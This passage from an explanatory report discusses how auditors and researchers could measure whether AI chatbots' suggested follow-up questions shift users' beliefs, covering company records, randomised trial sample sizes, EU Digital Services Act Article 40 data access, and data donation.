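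### Inspecting company records

Suggestions and answers don't show why a system chose a question, so auditors also need to see what the company trained it to do. The most useful records are the reward model's training data, the weight of each criterion in the final score, and the results of A/B tests, including those for rejected versions. Evidence that a company dropped a less alarming version only because it got 3% fewer clicks would be a better sign of recklessness than screenshots of its suggestions.

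Auditors could also use old A/B tests, rather than a new experiment, to estimate what share of users the suggestions divert. If a company ever hid its suggestions from a random group, its records show how many people in that group typed the same questions anyway. Auditors still wouldn't know what anyone came to believe.

### Randomised trials and how many people they need

The last step is to test the effect on beliefs. The company would randomly assign users who had agreed to take part in research to see the usual suggestions, no suggestions, or suggestions that meet the seven requirements. Comparing the first two groups would show how the current suggestions affect beliefs, and comparing the first and third would show whether the requirements help. Some participants should be new to the product, because earlier suggestions may already have influenced long-standing users.

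Researchers would survey everyone in each group, whether or not they clicked anything, because people who click may differ from the others to begin with. The survey should include questions with known answers, such as what Prevnar protects against, and questions about overall judgements, such as whether the vaccine is worth having. Researchers should repeat the survey several weeks later to see whether any change lasted.

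The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is:

*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²*

Here *d* is the difference between the groups' average beliefs, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there were no real effect, the trial would have a 5% chance of wrongly detecting one. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*, at 80%.

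| Assumption | Average effect (*d*) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| The average belief moves by 0.05 standard deviations | 0.05 | About 6,300 |
| Suggestions divert 20% of users, who each move by 0.1 | 0.02 | About 39,000 |
| Everyone reads the suggested answer and moves by 0.1 | 0.10 | About 1,600 |

If beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, as opinions of caffeine did in Leung and Urminsky's experiment, 0.02 standard deviations is half a point, the same as the average change in the original vaccine example. Detecting it takes about 25 times as many people as an experiment that makes everyone read the answer, because the effect is one-fifth the size and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

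The company would have to invite far more people than this, since many would ignore the survey. If one in five responded, it would need to invite about 195,000 people per group to get 39,000 responses. Asking about beliefs beforehand would help. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the number needed falls to about 20,000 per group:

*39,000 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 20,000*

However, surveying people about vaccines beforehand might make them pay more attention to the suggestions than usual. The survey would also have to reach them before they asked their question.

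A trial that finds no effect doesn't show that there is none. With 6,300 people per group, it would probably miss an average effect of 0.02. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how large an effect would matter, and report the range of effects that the results can't rule out. They should also check how much the changes vary between people, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

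### Why outsiders can seldom run the trial

Outside researchers can't hide suggestions from a random half of ChatGPT's users. They could pay people to install a browser extension that hides the suggestions, but it wouldn't work in the phone app, and people who knew researchers were watching might behave differently. The trial would also be expensive. At the $2 per survey that Karnam and colleagues paid participants, surveying 78,000 people twice would cost about $312,000, before any recruitment fees.

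Researchers would then have to either wait for participants to ask about the chosen topic or tell them to ask about it. If they assigned the topic, they could use fewer people, but they would learn less about ordinary use. A company with hundreds of millions of users can wait until enough people ask about vaccines.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal way to get data from very large platforms and search engines. To get internal data, they must first become "vetted researchers". Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces the conditions, which include belonging to a research organisation, being independent of commercial interests, disclosing their funding and being able to keep the data secure. The research must help to identify or understand systemic risks in the EU, or assess what companies are doing about them.

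The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) covers much of the data that an audit of suggested questions needs. Its examples of data that researchers can request include A/B test results, data used to personalise recommendations and records of what individual users saw. A company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative. Commercial concerns may justify tighter security, but a company can't automatically refuse a request because of them.

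Article 40 gives researchers access to data, but it doesn't explicitly require companies to run new experiments for them. If a company has measured only clicks, researchers can get data on those clicks but not on what users came to believe.

Getting any internal data has been slow. The application portal opened in October 2025, and by May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, some of them about AI features (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). None had led to access by then (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In a talk that September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators still hadn't approved any (summarised in Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). She also described companies' catalogues of available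 data as highly superficial. This makes it hard for researchers to know what to ask for, especially from search engines, whose internal data they understand less well than social media data.

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened, waited about 80 working days, and then learned that its application had failed on five of seven points. Among other things, the team hadn't said enough about its independence from commercial interests or shown that it could keep the data secure. These requirements are reasonable, but a company could replace its suggestion system several times while researchers go through rounds like this.

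As of early December 2026, Article 40 doesn't yet give researchers access to ChatGPT's data. The European Commission says OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which is later than the November deadline Stanciuc reported. Researchers will then be able to apply for access, but it's unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, who point out that many conversations don't involve a search. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators disagree, researchers might get data on suggestions below a web search but not on those below an ordinary answer.

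Google's search engine has been under these rules for longer, so its AI features are a more promising target for now. AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests for internal data, asking Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read its AI-written summaries. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this work, but Weller's talk less than two weeks later suggests the request was still waiting for approval. Researchers could make a similar request for Google's tests of follow-up questions in AI Mode. Article 40 still doesn't cover chatbots that the Commission hasn't designated.

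Article 40(12) gives researchers who don't work for a university a second route to data. It covers data that is publicly accessible in a service's interface, and non-profit groups can use it if they meet some of the same conditions. Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of "Publicly Accessible"* (2025) describes it as allowing researchers to collect or scrape what services display to users, which should help with auditing autocomplete. It's less clear that a follow-up suggestion in a private conversation is public, even when the auditor started the conversation. Weller reported that companies and researchers still disagree about what counts as publicly accessible.

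Companies under these rules also have to publish their risk assessments and their outside auditors' reports, which could show whether OpenAI treats suggested questions as a risk. However, under the text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union, companies can remove confidential information from the public versions if they give regulators the complete ones. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the documents legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has built a searchable library that lets an AI assistant find passages and cite the page. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of its ads, which auditors could compare with the labels on any sponsored suggestions.

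### Data donation and company-run trials

Data donation avoids much of this delay because people can request their own chat histories and pass them on, whether or not the Commission has designated the chatbot. Karnam and colleagues paid up to $12 per person for the survey and all the files. Their 300 participants weren't typical of the population, since 63% were under 35 and 61% were men.

Donated chat histories are better for studying closing offers than for studying suggestion buttons. A closing offer is part of the answer, so it stays in the record whether or not the user accepts it. The files that Karnam and colleagues describe contain prompts, answers and details such as the time and the model, but apparently not the buttons that users ignored. A question the user clicked may also look just like one they typed. Researchers could fill these gaps by asking some participants to record their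 screens for a week. They could also ask about participants' beliefs during that week, but they still wouldn't know what the same people would have believed without the suggestions.

Only a trial can answer that, and a company has reasons not to run one. A finding that its suggestions mislead people could damage its reputation and help anyone who wanted to sue, while a finding of no effect would gain it little. If it did run a trial, it could choose the topics or outcomes most likely to make it look good. Outside researchers could limit this by writing the survey and publishing the analysis plan before the trial begins, under an agreement that lets them report any result. The company would still assign users to groups and handle the data, so the researchers would need to check that it followed the plan.

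Regulators could also ask a designated company whether it has ever measured what users believe after seeing its suggestions. Article 40 lets them require the company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them.
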